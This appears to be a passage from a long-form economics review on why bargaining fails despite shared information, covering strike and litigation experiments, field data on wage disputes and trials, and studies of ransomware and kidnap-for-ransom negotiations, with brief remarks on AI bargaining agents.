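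Theory predicts strikes in only some games of this kind. The uninformed player's choice is like A's in the earlier gamble. If the sum is equally likely to be $6 or $2, a single demand for just under $6 earns almost $3 on average. That is more than a safe demand for just under $2 would earn, but it causes a strike half the time. If the smaller sum were $4, the safe demand would earn more, so there would be no strikes.

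Forsythe and colleagues compared two kinds of game. In the first, even the best arrangement may need some strikes to keep the informed player honest, while in the second it needs none. They found this distinction very helpful in explaining when strikes happened.

They also found that players differed a lot in how they felt about risk and how much they cared about the other player's earnings. These preferences are private information too, and announcing the size of the sum doesn't reveal them. Two players may both know there is $6 to share without either knowing whether the other would rather get nothing than accept $1.

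This may help explain why strikes continue when both players know the sum. In *Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes*, Sopher (1990) had pairs bargain over a known sum that shrank each period. Strikes were frequent and did not disappear over time. The results gave some support to the joint-cost theory, which predicts fewer strikes when the two sides' combined cost of striking is higher. Higher combined costs also widen the bargaining range.

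In *Why Wait to Settle?*, Sullivan (2016) studied how long bargainers take to settle a dispute. Private information on one side caused delay in several bargaining environments, and in some treatments it increased the average time by as much as 90%. Removing it would therefore cut the average time by about 47% at most. Sullivan adds that the results don't clearly confirm every part of the theory, and that private information may be only one of several causes of delay.

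### One case file, two estimates

Two sides with the same evidence might still disagree about what it means. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested this with a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes the procedure:

1. Both players read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas, and each knew that the other had the same pages. The motorcyclist was suing the driver for $100,000.
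2. Each player guessed how much a judge who had read the file had awarded, and got a small bonus for coming within $5,000. Each also said what settlement would be fair.
3. They had 30 minutes to settle, and made simultaneous offers every five minutes. Each round without a deal added $5,000 to each side's legal fees.
4. If they never settled, the driver paid the judge's award, which was $30,560, and each side paid $25,000 in fees.

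The players received $1 for every $10,000 in the case. Some learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Those who knew from the start settled less often. Private information about the case can't explain the difference, because both groups had the same file. The researchers concluded that people read evidence selectively once they know their side, and find it hard to see the other side's case as a neutral reader would. Autor notes that the timing no longer seemed to matter after controlling for the players' differing perceptions.

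The size of this effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Players who knew their role early again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis favoured a model with no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still consider the replication successful. In their data, players' tendency to give more weight to legal arguments for their own side accounted for the whole effect of knowing their role early.

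In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) later tried to correct the bias. They used the same lawsuit with 98 business students, who all knew their role before reading the file. Half also read a short warning that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then had to list those weaknesses.

| | No extra task | Listed weaknesses in their own case |
|---|---|---|
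| Number of pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average gap between the motorcyclist's and driver's guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |

The percentages come from nine failures in one group and one in the other, so the true difference could be much smaller. The warning also hinted at how the researchers hoped people would behave. In the group that listed weaknesses, pairs whose guesses were further apart did not take longer to settle. The task may therefore have made people more willing to compromise, as well as making their guesses more accurate.

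Different guesses about the award don't fully explain the failures either. Among the ten pairs that never settled, the motorcyclist's guess was on average $41,800 higher than the driver's. But at the start, going to the judge would cost the two sides a combined total of about $50,000 in fees, so a pair with that gap still had deals available that both should have preferred. As they held out, they spent those fees, and by the last rounds settling would save so little that the gap between their guesses ruled out a deal.

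Babcock and colleagues had earlier tried just telling people about the bias, which reduced neither the bias nor the number of failures to settle. People who had been told about it expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Their more accurate view of their opponent didn't help them settle because they still misjudged their own case.

Extra background information can make bargainers' ideas of a fair outcome more biased towards their own side. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found this in experiments where a failure to settle led to a costly strike. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides were more biased. Extra information may increase bias because it gives each side more facts to choose from.

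Professionals are probably prone to the same bias. Babcock and colleagues cite evidence of it among experienced trial lawyers and people who negotiate teachers' contracts. They doubt that experience would remove it, because someone who keeps getting worse rulings than they expected can blame the judges.

### Fighting when power is about to shift

In the experiments on lawsuits, people could have avoided every bargaining failure by judging the case the same way. Shared judgment may not be enough to prevent failure when power is shifting. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley tested this in 2009 with 72 students, who knew all the rules and probabilities.

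In each round, a proposer offers a responder part of a prize worth 1. If the responder refuses, each pays 0.2 and a lottery decides who gets the whole prize in that round and every later one. The responder has a 70% chance of winning the lottery in the first round but 30% from the second round on. The chance that the game continues after each round was 30% for half the students and 70% for the other half.

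With a 30% chance of continuing, a game lasts 1.43 rounds on average, so fighting at once is worth 0.7 × 1.43 − 0.2 = 0.8 to the responder. A responder who accepts the first offer can expect only about 0.07 from later rounds, so they should refuse any first offer below 0.73. The proposer should therefore offer 0.73, and the responder should accept it without a fight.

With a 70% chance of continuing after each round, a game lasts 3.33 rounds on average, and fighting immediately is worth 2.13. Even if the proposer offered the entire first prize, accepting would be worth only 1.56, so the responder should always fight.

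Each student played every other student in their session once, then played them all again. The results below come from the second set of games, when the students had more experience.

| Chance that the game continues | First offers that theory expects responders to refuse | First offers that responders refused |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 51% |
| 70% | 100% | 63% |

The commitment problem had the predicted effect, but the effect was much smaller than in theory. If there were no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The evidence is stronger for offers of at least half the prize, which responders refused 45% of the time in the shorter games and 61% of the time in the longer ones. Power shifted in all of Tingley's games, so the experiment shows how much a longer future adds to the problem, but not how often the same people would have fought if power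 had stayed the same.

In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) used a different model, in which a fight changes the two sides' future positions. They too found that people chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important.

The high rate of refusal in Tingley's shorter games needs a different explanation. Proposers offered only 0.63 on average, up from 0.56 the first time through, and a responder who cared only about money should have refused such an offer. The proposers had enough information to work this out, but many either didn't or hoped that the responder would settle for less. Knowing the rules and the odds did not give them an accurate model of what the other player would accept.

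### What remains, and what AI bargainers might inherit

These experiments suggest that removing private information makes agreement easier and quicker, but often leaves a lot of disagreement. They used different games and measured different things, so they don't give a single figure for the effect. Sullivan's estimate of delay is the most direct. The failures among people with identical case files and in Tingley's shorter games show how much conflict can remain when the facts are no longer private, at least among students with little practice.

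Better modelling of the other side would prevent some of the remaining conflict. A proposer who knew that the responder would refuse anything below 0.73 could have offered that much. In the longer games, a proposer with the same knowledge would only have learned that no offer was enough. In the lawsuit, each side needed to understand its own case better more than it needed to understand its opponent.

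An AI bargainer might avoid some of these mistakes. It could quickly calculate what a responder should accept over many rounds, which the students learned slowly if at all. It might not resent a low offer, although its owner could want it to refuse unfair deals. Two owners could also recreate the condition in which players learned their role late. They would ask a fresh copy of a model to read the file and estimate the award, without telling it which side it was on, and then have their own agents bargain from that estimate.

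But an agent that knows from the start whose side it is on is more like the players who learned their role first. Stark and Milyavsky note that lawyers and law students tend to be overconfident and to judge fairness in a self-serving way when they act for a client, so people can show this bias on someone else's behalf. A language model could learn the same bias from human arguments in its training data, or from training that rewards it for winning. If it responds as people did, warning it about the bias would help little, and having it list the weaknesses in its own case before it makes an offer would work better.

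## Field data from strikes and lawsuits

Unlike the students in these experiments, unions and firms bargain over years of wages, and many lawyers settle claims for a living, but strikes and trials still happen. If a strike ends with a wage of $25 an hour, both sides would have done better to agree on $25 at the start, because the workers lost pay and the firm lost output. The economist John Hicks concluded in 1932 that most strikes result from faulty negotiation. Any theory of strikes therefore faces a problem that economists call the Hicks paradox. If a theory could predict how a strike would end, both sides could use it to agree on that outcome in advance, and the strike wouldn't happen.

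Private information could resolve the paradox, because a union that doesn't know how profitable a firm is can't predict what settlement a strike will produce. Strikes and lawsuits are good tests of this explanation because governments and courts record thousands of them. However, the records rarely show what each side knew, so researchers have to infer it from wages, delays and verdicts.

### Striking to find out what a firm can pay

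Suppose a worker's labour is worth $200 a day to a prosperous firm and $120 a day to a struggling one. The firm knows which kind it is, but the union thinks there is a 70% chance that it is prosperous. The new contract covers 300 working days. Workers earn nothing during a strike, and the union can revise its demand only after striking for 60 days.

Either firm would accept a wage of $120. The union can instead ask for $136 and, if the firm refuses, strike for 60 days before settling for $120. A prosperous firm will accept $136, because making $64 a day for 300 days is as good as making $80 a day for the 240 days left after a strike, but a struggling firm will refuse. The union takes the risk because this plan gives it $37,200 per worker on average, compared with $36,000 from demanding $120.

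In a screening model, the union uses its demands to separate firms that can afford to pay more from firms that can't. This model predicts that longer strikes end in lower wages, since only firms that can't afford to pay more will endure them. In a signalling model, the firm shows that its profits are low by waiting before it makes an offer. In a model of attrition, each side holds out for its preferred terms until one gives in. *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data* (Kennan and Wilson, 1989) works out what each kind of model predicts about the frequency and length of strikes, how quickly they settle and at what wage, and compares these predictions with studies of strikes in Canada and the United States.

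Tracy (1986), in *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes*, modelled how often strikes happen and how long they last when the union is unsure of the firm's future profits. He found some support for the model in major American contract negotiations from 1973 to 1977.

The prediction about wages allows a more direct test. McConnell (1989), in *Strikes, Wages, and Private Information*, found that in a large sample of American contracts, real wages were about 3% lower after a 100-day strike. An earlier version, a working paper with almost the same title, used about 3,000 contracts from 1970 to 1981.

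Even a 3% difference in wages could be enough to separate more profitable firms from less profitable ones. If a contract runs for three years, a firm that endures a 100-day strike saves 3% of wages over the remaining 995 days, or about 30 days' wages, but loses 100 days of profit. The strike is therefore worth enduring only if the firm's daily profit from its workers is less than about 30% of their daily wages.

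David Card's *Strikes and Wages* (1990) did not find the same decline in Canadian contracts. *Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats* gives a possible reason by allowing the harm from a strike to change as it goes on. For example, a firm that stockpiled 30 days of inventory before the strike deadline would lose little in the first month and much more once the inventory ran out, which would strengthen the union. This could raise the wages agreed after longer strikes and hide the decline that screening would otherwise cause.

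Card's result therefore doesn't rule out private information, but it counts against the simplest version of the theory. Allowing threats to change also makes the theory harder to test, because it can then fit the data whether or not wages fall. A researcher would need to know about inventories, replacement workers and strike funds to tell whether the explanation was right in a particular case.

### How fast offers could shorten a dispute

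The example depends heavily on the 60-day wait between offers. If the union could revise its demand after one day, a prosperous firm could refuse and get the lower wage the next day, so it would pay at most $120.27 to avoid a strike, which would last only a day. In *Bargaining and Strikes*, Hart (1989) explains that private information about profits can't by itself produce long strikes if the two sides bargain very frequently and can't commit themselves. He shows that long strikes become possible if there is a small but significant delay between offers and the firm's profitability may start to decline during the strike.

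AI agents could exchange offers in seconds, so on this theory their disputes over private information should be short. But they may be better than unions at making binding commitments. If the union in the example could commit to striking for the whole contract unless it got $200 a day, a prosperous firm would agree and a struggling firm would refuse. The union's average would rise to $42,000 per worker, but each refusal would waste $36,000 of labour per worker over the entire contract, compared with $7,200 in the 60-day strike.

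### Disputes without strikes

When their contract expires, American workers can strike, or they can hold out, which means they keep working under the old terms while negotiations continue. Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, studied 5,002 American negotiations from 1970 to 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers. They found disputes in 57% of the negotiations, most of which were holdouts.

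| | Share of negotiations | Median length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 10% | 27 days | 43 days |
| Holdout | 47% | 32 days | 63 days |

In another 0.4% of negotiations, the firm locked the workers out. The lengths above leave out disputes that ended by the day after the contract expired, and the time strikers spent holding out before they stopped work. With that time included, the median for strikes is 53 days. After the first week, about 11% of the remaining disputes settled each week, so it took around six weeks for half of them to end.

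Holding out harms both sides less than a strike does, but it is still wasteful. Workers may do exactly what the old contract requires and no more, which slows production. Changes that would raise productivity have to wait for the new contract, and customers may avoid a firm that could soon face a strike.

In Cramton and Tracy's model, the union knows only the range in which the firm's value for its workers lies. It chooses between striking and holding out, in which case workers still earn the old wage, and then makes an offer. A firm with a high value accepts at once, while one with a low value shows this by letting the dispute continue. A strike is worth its extra cost over holding out only if the old wage has become low enough. The model therefore predicts more strikes after inflation has eroded wages or unemployment has fallen, which matches the data.

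The share of negotiations that led to a strike varied much more from year to year than the share that led to any dispute. Unions mainly switched between striking and holding out. Someone who counted only strikes could wrongly conclude that conflict had fallen when workers were holding out instead. *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes*, a later survey by Cramton and Tracy, reports that the model explains the data much better when it includes holdouts.

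An AI agent's equivalent of a holdout might be to deliver slowly or cooperate minimally under an old agreement. Better modelling might prevent such disputes, or it might just help an agent choose a less damaging form of pressure. A record of lawsuits and broken contracts would not fully capture either effect.

### Opening the accounts

If the union in the example could see the firm's accounts, it would demand $200 from a prosperous firm and $120 from a struggling one, and there would be no strikes. A prosperous firm would lose its information rent of $64 a day, so it has a strong reason to keep its accounts closed. But a struggling firm would gain from opening its accounts if the union shared any of the savings from avoiding a strike.

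American law puts some pressure on employers to back up what they tell unions. The Supreme Court ruled in 1956 that an employer that claims it can't afford a raise, and then refuses to give the union any proof, may be failing to bargain in good faith. Employers can often avoid having to provide proof by saying that they won't pay more, rather than that they can't.

Japanese firms often shared confidential business information with unions through regular consultation committees. *Information Sharing and Collective Bargaining in Japan* (Morishima, 1991) used a 1981 survey of these committees to study the effects. Where firms shared more, wage negotiations were shorter and easier, and unions tended to ask for and accept smaller raises. Firms seem to have gained from both the quicker talks and the lower wages. Workers also avoided longer disputes but were paid less, although the smaller raises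 may have protected some jobs.

Morishima contrasts this with a similar American study, in which sharing information increased labour's bargaining power. The two results are compatible if some accounts show that a firm is struggling, which gives the union reason to ask for less, and others reveal hidden profits, which let it ask for more. A firm that can choose when to share its accounts will tend to do so when they support a lower wage. Firms may also share more with unions they already get on with, and talks with those unions would be easier anyway, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the difference came from the information.

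*Information sharing in union-firm relationships* gives a theoretical argument that an agreement to share information should make a deal more likely, but that an uninformed union may lower its wage demand to make acceptance more likely. The lower wage can raise the combined gains of the union and the firm, so in some circumstances they do better without full information. As in the bargain between A and B, opening the firm's accounts to the union prevents strikes only if the union would otherwise have risked one. In the strike example, the union takes that risk when the chance that the firm is prosperous is above 60%.

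### Two theories of why cases go to trial

A trial presents the same puzzle as a strike, since both sides could save their legal fees by settling for the expected award beforehand. Lucian Bebchuk's *Litigation and Settlement Under Imperfect Information* (1984) attributes the failure to settle to private information. Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. The plaintiff would win with probability 80% if the defendant was careless and 20% if the defendant was careful. The defendant knows which is true, but the plaintiff thinks the two equally likely.

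A careless defendant will pay up to $90,000 to avoid a trial and a careful one up to $30,000, but only the defendant knows which type it is. If the plaintiff demands $90,000, careless defendants pay and careful ones go to trial, which gives the plaintiff $50,000 on average. Every defendant would accept a demand for $30,000, but the plaintiff expects more from demanding $90,000 and does so. Plaintiffs then win just 20% of trials because only careful defendants reach trial, although they would win half if every case went to court. If only the plaintiff had private information instead, plaintiffs with strong cases would refuse low offers and would win most trials. Klerman and colleagues note in *Litigation and Selection* (2018) that the vast majority of litigation models give private information to only one side.

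George Priest and Benjamin Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) gives a different explanation, in which both sides estimate the merits with error. In a negligence case, both might know how careful the law requires people to be but be unsure how careful the defendant was. They go to trial if these errors make the plaintiff sufficiently more optimistic about the plaintiff's case than the defendant is. With the fees above, their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning must differ by more than 20 percentage points.

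The two sides are most likely to disagree enough about the plaintiff's chance of winning to go to trial when the case is close. In an example from *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025), their estimates of the defendant's care differ by one standard deviation of the usual error. If the plaintiff thinks the case falls exactly on the legal line, the plaintiff puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%, so they go to trial. If the plaintiff thinks the case falls two standard deviations on the defendant's side of the line, the estimates are 2.2% and 0.1%, so they settle. Because trials involve mostly close cases, when few cases reach trial, plaintiffs should win about half of those that do.

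| | Private information | Differing expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Source of disagreement | One side knows the odds and the other doesn't | Both estimate the odds with error |
| Cases that reach trial | Those the informed side expects to win | Close cases |
| Plaintiffs' win rate when few cases reach trial | Near 0% or 100% | Near 50% |
| What would prevent trials | Showing the uninformed side the evidence | Making both sides' estimates more accurate |

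In Priest and Klein's model, trials disappear as both sides' errors in estimating the case shrink to zero. Since only cases near the line between winning and losing go to trial, halving the errors roughly halves the number of trials once the errors are small. This is the clearest support in the litigation literature for the idea that more accurate agents fight less. But the agents in this model become more accurate about the case rather than about each other.

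The model also leaves out reasoning about the other side. Klerman and Lee note that it doesn't use later developments in game theory and assumes the parties will settle whenever some settlement would benefit both. Fey and Ramsay's dice example implies that a plaintiff should become less confident on learning that the defendant is willing to go to court. The model also treats optimism as the result of chance, whereas the laboratory lawsuits suggest that some of it comes from self-serving bias.

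### Which theory fits the records

Waldfogel (1998), in *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, tested the two theories against how plaintiffs' win rates changed with the share of cases that reached trial. For trials, the pattern fit differing expectations and not private information. But one side won most of the cases that judges decided before trial, which is a sign of private information early in litigation.

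Waldfogel reconciles these findings by suggesting that settlements and early rulings remove both likely winners and likely losers, leaving mostly uncertain cases for trial. The two theories may therefore describe different stages of a lawsuit. Private information matters most at the start, and disagreement about close cases matters more once the parties have seen the evidence.

Klerman and Lee report that a large body of research confirms Priest and Klein's general claim that cases that go to trial differ from those that settle, but that the prediction of a 50% win rate has only modest support. The exact prediction is almost impossible to test, because it applies as errors approach zero, when there would be no trials to observe. Chang and a co-author found strongly suggestive evidence for Priest and Klein's model in about half a million observations from Taiwan.

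Win rates also depend on how much each side has at stake. Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would win less than half of trials if defendants had more to lose, and Klerman and Lee say that tests have partly confirmed this. For example, a hospital that loses one lawsuit may attract others, so it has more reason than the patient to settle cases it would probably lose. In *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, Waldfogel (1993) used win rates and trial rates to infer that defendants have more at stake in tort cases (those over injuries and other wrongs), while plaintiffs have more at stake in contract and property disputes. He also inferred that outcomes are most uncertain in tort cases.

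One side in a dispute may be unsure about the other's willingness to fight rather than about the merits of the case. Eisenberg and Farber assumed that individuals vary more than companies in how costly they find litigation, which makes it harder for a defendant to guess whether an individual will drop a weak claim or take it to court. In data on over 200,000 American federal lawsuits, individual plaintiffs went to trial more often than companies did and won less often. This fits their model, although individuals might also lose more because they can afford less legal help.

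### Making both sides show their evidence

Before a trial, American civil courts make the two sides share evidence through a procedure called discovery. Each side can demand relevant documents from the other, send it written questions and question witnesses under oath. Judges can punish a party that hides evidence. Both sides therefore learn about the merits of the case, and so about what the other side can expect from a trial.

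In a malpractice case, a patient whose operation went badly may not know whether the doctor made a mistake until the hospital hands over its records. If the records show good care, the patient has reason to drop the case, and if they show a mistake, the hospital has reason to settle. Farber and White (1991), in *Medical Malpractice*, found that cases ended earlier when the parties were more certain, either way, about whether there had been negligence. This fits the idea that exchanging evidence ends disputes, but cases with clear evidence may also be simpler in other ways.

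Farber and White's (1993) follow-up study, *A Comparison of Formal and Informal Dispute Resolution in Medical Malpractice*, examined a large hospital's informal complaint process and found signs that both sides lacked information. Patients seemed to know little about the quality of their care, and the hospital didn't know which patients were litigious. The process appeared to resolve many complaints before anyone sued. Patients can learn about their care from medical records, but the hospital can learn little from those records about how far a patient will pursue a complaint.

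Discovery also costs money. In the example based on Bebchuk's model, half of all cases go to trial, which wastes $10,000 per case on average. If the plaintiff could learn through discovery which defendants were careless, at a cost of $4,000 to each side, there would be no trials and the overall saving would be $2,000 per case. But defendants wouldn't agree to it, because the plaintiff would get the whole benefit of avoiding trials and the defendant would pay $4,000 more.

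If only 20% of defendants were careless, the plaintiff would make the safe demand anyway, and discovery would waste $8,000 per case. But it would also make careless defendants pay $90,000 instead of $30,000, which a court may want because courts exist partly to make people pay for the harm they cause. Private information can therefore prevent conflict while making the result less just.

A plaintiff can also use the expense of discovery as a threat. If a search through old records would cost a company $50,000, the company might pay $20,000 to end a groundless claim. Judges can limit disproportionate demands, but they have to learn about the case first. AI systems that search documents cheaply could weaken this threat, but they could also make it cheaper to send many demands.

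Discovery requires each side to share facts about the merits of a case, but it generally doesn't extend to what clients tell their lawyers, including the least they would accept. American courts also usually don't let one side use the other's settlement offers to prove that a claim is valid, so a defendant can offer money without admitting fault. These rules therefore leave each side's reservation value partly private.

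### Selection, repeat dealings and enforcement

Court records leave out people who were harmed but never sued, and Cramton and Tracy's data leave out small workplaces. Better information might also change who appears in the records. Discovery can show patients whether a doctor made a mistake, which gives them an extra reason to sue, so it could increase the number of lawsuits even if it reduced the share that reached trial.

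Unions and firms also renegotiate every few years. Cramton and Tracy model a single contract and acknowledge that they leave out the effect of today's wage on the next negotiation. A union might strike partly to show that it would strike again, and a hospital might fight a small claim to discourage other claims. Knowing the other side's finances would not remove these motives. They could be stronger for an AI agent that bargains with thousands of counterparts under one policy, because every counterpart could learn from a single refusal.

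The data also come mostly from disputes in which both sides could rely on a court to enforce a deal. Without a court, a commitment problem may prevent a settlement even if both sides share all their evidence.

A court also makes it safer to reveal information. It can order a company that receives a rival's trade secrets to use them only in the lawsuit, and punish the company if it disobeys. Such an order might have persuaded the tough B with a weak spot to allow an inspection. AI agents that act for companies under the same legal system could use these protections today, but agents acting for rival states, or outside anyone's control, would have to build their own.

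## Field data from ransom and extortion

Neither an extortionist nor a victim can ask a court to enforce their deal, so each relies on what it can find out about the other. The earlier theory of threats predicts that an extortionist who learns what a victim can pay will demand more, but won't necessarily be refused more often. Records of ransomware attacks and kidnappings allow a rough test of this prediction. The targets in all the cases below are people and organisations, not AI systems.

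### What Dutch companies paid

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many attackers also copy the files and threaten to publish them. In *Ransomware*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2022) studied 353 attacks that organisations reported to the Dutch police between 2019 and mid-2022. Data theft and the victim having insurance both helped predict the opening demand, and the victim's revenue probably did too. But 56% of the police files didn't record the opening demand and 65% didn't record whether data had been stolen, so the researchers estimated the missing values statistically.

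In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues extended the police data to the end of 2022 and added cases from a company that helps victims recover. Of 430 victims, 121 paid. The average payment was €431,000, but half of the payments were €35,000 or less.

| Victims | Share that paid | Average payment by those that paid |
|---|---|---|
| Insured | 44% | €708,000 |
| Not insured | 24% | €133,000 |
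| Data stolen | 40% | €1,231,000 |
| No confirmed theft of data | 25% | €89,000 |
| Could restore everything from backups | 11% | €1,513,000 |
| No backups | 27% | €51,000 |

The last two rows show why such comparisons can mislead. Victims with working backups seldom paid, but those that did paid about 30 times as much as victims with none. Firms with very valuable data probably keep better backups and also pay more when they have to. The backups themselves are unlikely to have raised the price.

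The researchers therefore used the 382 attacks with complete records to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. Among victims that paid, those with insurance paid about 2.8 times as much, and those whose data had been stolen paid about 4.4 times as much (the paper's summary gives 5.5). These estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply a plausible range of 1.6 to 5 for insurance and 2 to 9 for stolen data. Payments also rose with revenue, but much less than proportionally. The paper's two figures for this effect imply that a firm with twice the revenue paid between 9% and 31% more.

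None of these three factors had a detectable effect on whether victims paid at all. Whether they paid depended mainly on whether they could restore their files and whether they had hired the recovery company. The lack of a detectable effect is roughly what the theory predicts when an attacker tailors its price to each victim. But the data are also compatible with insured victims having anywhere from a third to almost twice the odds of paying that uninsured victims had.

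Even the clearer results don't establish that attackers' knowledge raised the ransom. The records show whether a victim had insurance, but not whether the attacker knew. Insured victims may haggle less because someone else is paying, although this can't explain the link between insurance and the opening demand, which attackers set before any haggling. Attackers may also bother to steal data only when a firm already looks rich. Stolen data can both reveal what the victim can afford and give the attacker something to threaten it with, and the estimate of 4.4 combines these two effects.

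Many attacks are also missing from the records. Of the recovery company's 55 Dutch clients, 34 had gone to the police. Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, tried to measure this gap by comparing police reports with recovery companies' records and the websites where attackers publish stolen data. According to Computer Weekly, Meurs's research indicates that small businesses are less likely than larger ones to report an attack.

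### Reading the victim's accounts

*Inside LockBit* (2025) gives more direct evidence that attackers research their victims. It examines the negotiation chats of LockBit, a criminal group that supplies ransomware to partners who carry out the attacks. Several times, the attackers pointed victims to their own insurance contracts, which were among the stolen files, and said the policy would cover the ransom. In another chat, an attacker cited the balance on the victim's bank statements. It is less clear that attackers seek out insured firms, since they usually find the policy only after breaking in.

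Attackers can also look up a company's revenue in commercial databases. Meurs and his colleagues took their revenue figures from the same kind of source, reasoning that an attacker would act on the published number even if it was wrong. Some attackers leave the price out of the ransom note and tell the victim to make contact, which gives the attackers time to choose one.

The Dutch data include groups at both extremes. eCh0raix attacked storage devices and left every victim a note with the same fixed price. Its demands averaged €750, or about 0.06% of its victims' average revenue of €1.3 million. Conti negotiated with its victims, and its demands averaged €6.6 million, or 1.5% of their average revenue of €437 million. These averages come from only 10 eCh0raix attacks and 19 Conti attacks, and Conti could charge more partly because it locked up whole networks.

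### Keeping kidnappers ignorant

Kidnappers seldom see a victim's accounts, and insurers try to keep that information hidden. In *Held to ransom* (2019), the political economist Anja Shortland explains that companies don't tell employees about their kidnap insurance, so that a hostage can't draw the company into the negotiation. The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation* adds that confirming a policy exists usually voids it. Where possible, negotiators also have a relatively poor party do the talking, such as the family or a struggling subsidiary.

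Kidnappers start with an enormous demand and learn from the family's opening offer. In The Conversation's *Inside the ransom business*, Shortland writes that if a family offers a million dollars straight away, the kidnappers will conclude that it has much more. Offers that start low and rise by smaller and smaller amounts suggest that the money is running out.

Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Kidnap Insurance* (2017) quotes an example from Shortland's research. Kidnappers in Mexico demanded $1 million for a company's owner and threatened to mutilate him. The insurer's adviser knew that similar cases in the area had settled for around $100,000. The hostage's brother offered $40,000 and gradually raised the offer. After 16 days, the hostage's wife pawned her wedding and engagement rings to bring the total to $99,814, and the kidnappers released him.

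The victim's side had the better model of its opponent in this negotiation. It knew roughly what the kidnappers would accept, while the kidnappers could only guess what the family could raise. Insurers have this advantage because everyone who sells kidnap insurance works through one market, Lloyd's of London. *Governing kidnap for ransom* (Shortland, 2016) describes how members of this market exchange information about past cases and can lose access to it if they pay too much.

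Knowing what kidnappers value can also lead to cheaper deals. In Yemen, a group holding an aid worker first demanded $500,000. A former soldier working for the insured charity negotiated through tribal elders for 36 days, until the local sheikh indicated that a new generator for his village would be enough.

However, secrecy about a family's finances can prolong captivity. *The Price of a Life*, a chapter of Shortland's book, explains that kidnappers release a hostage only once they think they have extracted all they can. Families have to convince them of this through painful signals, such as holding out despite threats. A long captivity resembles a long strike, in which a union holds out to learn what a firm can pay. If kidnappers could see a family's bank balance, they might settle sooner, but for more money.

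The available figures can't show how much secrecy about a family's finances prolongs a kidnapping. CIR Magazine's *Kidnap* (2020) reports that 81% of the kidnappings tracked by the consultancy Control Risks in 2016 lasted less than a week and 4% lasted more than four weeks. Shortland says that most insured cases also end within a week. But many short kidnappings are robberies in which the kidnappers drive the victim to a cash machine, and there is no matched group of families whose finances the kidnappers knew to compare with the others.

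The Economist gives Shortland's estimate that 9% of uninsured hostages kidnapped for money die during negotiations, compared with 2% of insured ones. Secrecy can't explain the whole difference, because insured victims also have professional negotiators, and their employers may have arranged better security or avoided the most dangerous areas. One of the negotiators' main rules is never to raise an offer in response to a threat, because kidnappers who see that violence works will use more of it. This also hides the family's breaking point, which is probably the most dangerous thing for a kidnapper to learn.

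### Money moved and harm added

Ransomware doesn't quite fit the earlier four-factor formula for expected destruction, because the attacker locks the files before making a demand. Every attack therefore does damage, whether or not the victim pays.

Most of a victim's loss comes from that damage, not the ransom. In attacks recorded only by the Dutch police, ransoms averaged about €63,000 across all victims. Victims in the earlier police data estimated their total losses at about €433,000 on average. The samples differ slightly and the victims' estimates are rough, but the ransom seems to account for only about a seventh of the loss. The 2022 study has conflicting results on whether paying changed a victim's total loss, and the LockBit chats show that victims who pay don't always get all their files back.

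When attackers learn about a firm's revenue or insurance, the direct effect is therefore mostly that more money passes from the victim to them. Other knowledge lets them do more harm. Attackers find and delete backups, which leaves the victim with less reason to refuse. Of the victims whose backups were unusable, 58% paid. Stealing sensitive files also gives attackers another harm to threaten. Computer Weekly reports an average loss of €514,000 per attack in Meurs's research and €2.1 million where data was stolen, although attackers may have chosen larger firms for data theft.

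Higher ransoms can also add harm by attracting more attackers. For decades, Somali pirates seized a few ships a year and released them for low six-figure sums. In Good Authority's *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (2016), Shortland argues that piracy surged after nervous negotiators began offering millions, and that it took a costly military intervention to stop it. The offers showed the pirates how much shipowners would pay, so the pirates didn't need to research anyone's finances.

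Secrecy can reduce total harm by keeping ransoms low, even if each case takes longer to resolve. If it doubled the average captivity, hostages would still spend less time captive overall as long as it prevented more than half of all kidnappings. Insurance could encourage kidnapping if criminals assume that foreigners are insured. But if insurance really cut the risk of death from 9% to 2%, kidnappings would have to become 4.5 times as common for as many hostages to die as without it.

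Ransomware insurers have had less success than kidnap insurers in keeping ransoms down. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance*, based partly on a workshop with 25 specialists in the two crimes, found that cyber insurers had neither agreed on how to negotiate nor found ways to lower ransoms, especially where attackers had stolen data. In King's College London's *From Somali Pirates to Ransomware* (2026), Shortland says that insurers at first paid small ransoms without question, and that ransoms kept growing as hackers read firms' accounts or charged a percentage of turnover. The contrast with kidnapping fits the idea that an informed extortionist takes more. But other differences could also explain it, since some states protect hackers, and cyber insurers compete in a larger market where no single club can discipline them.

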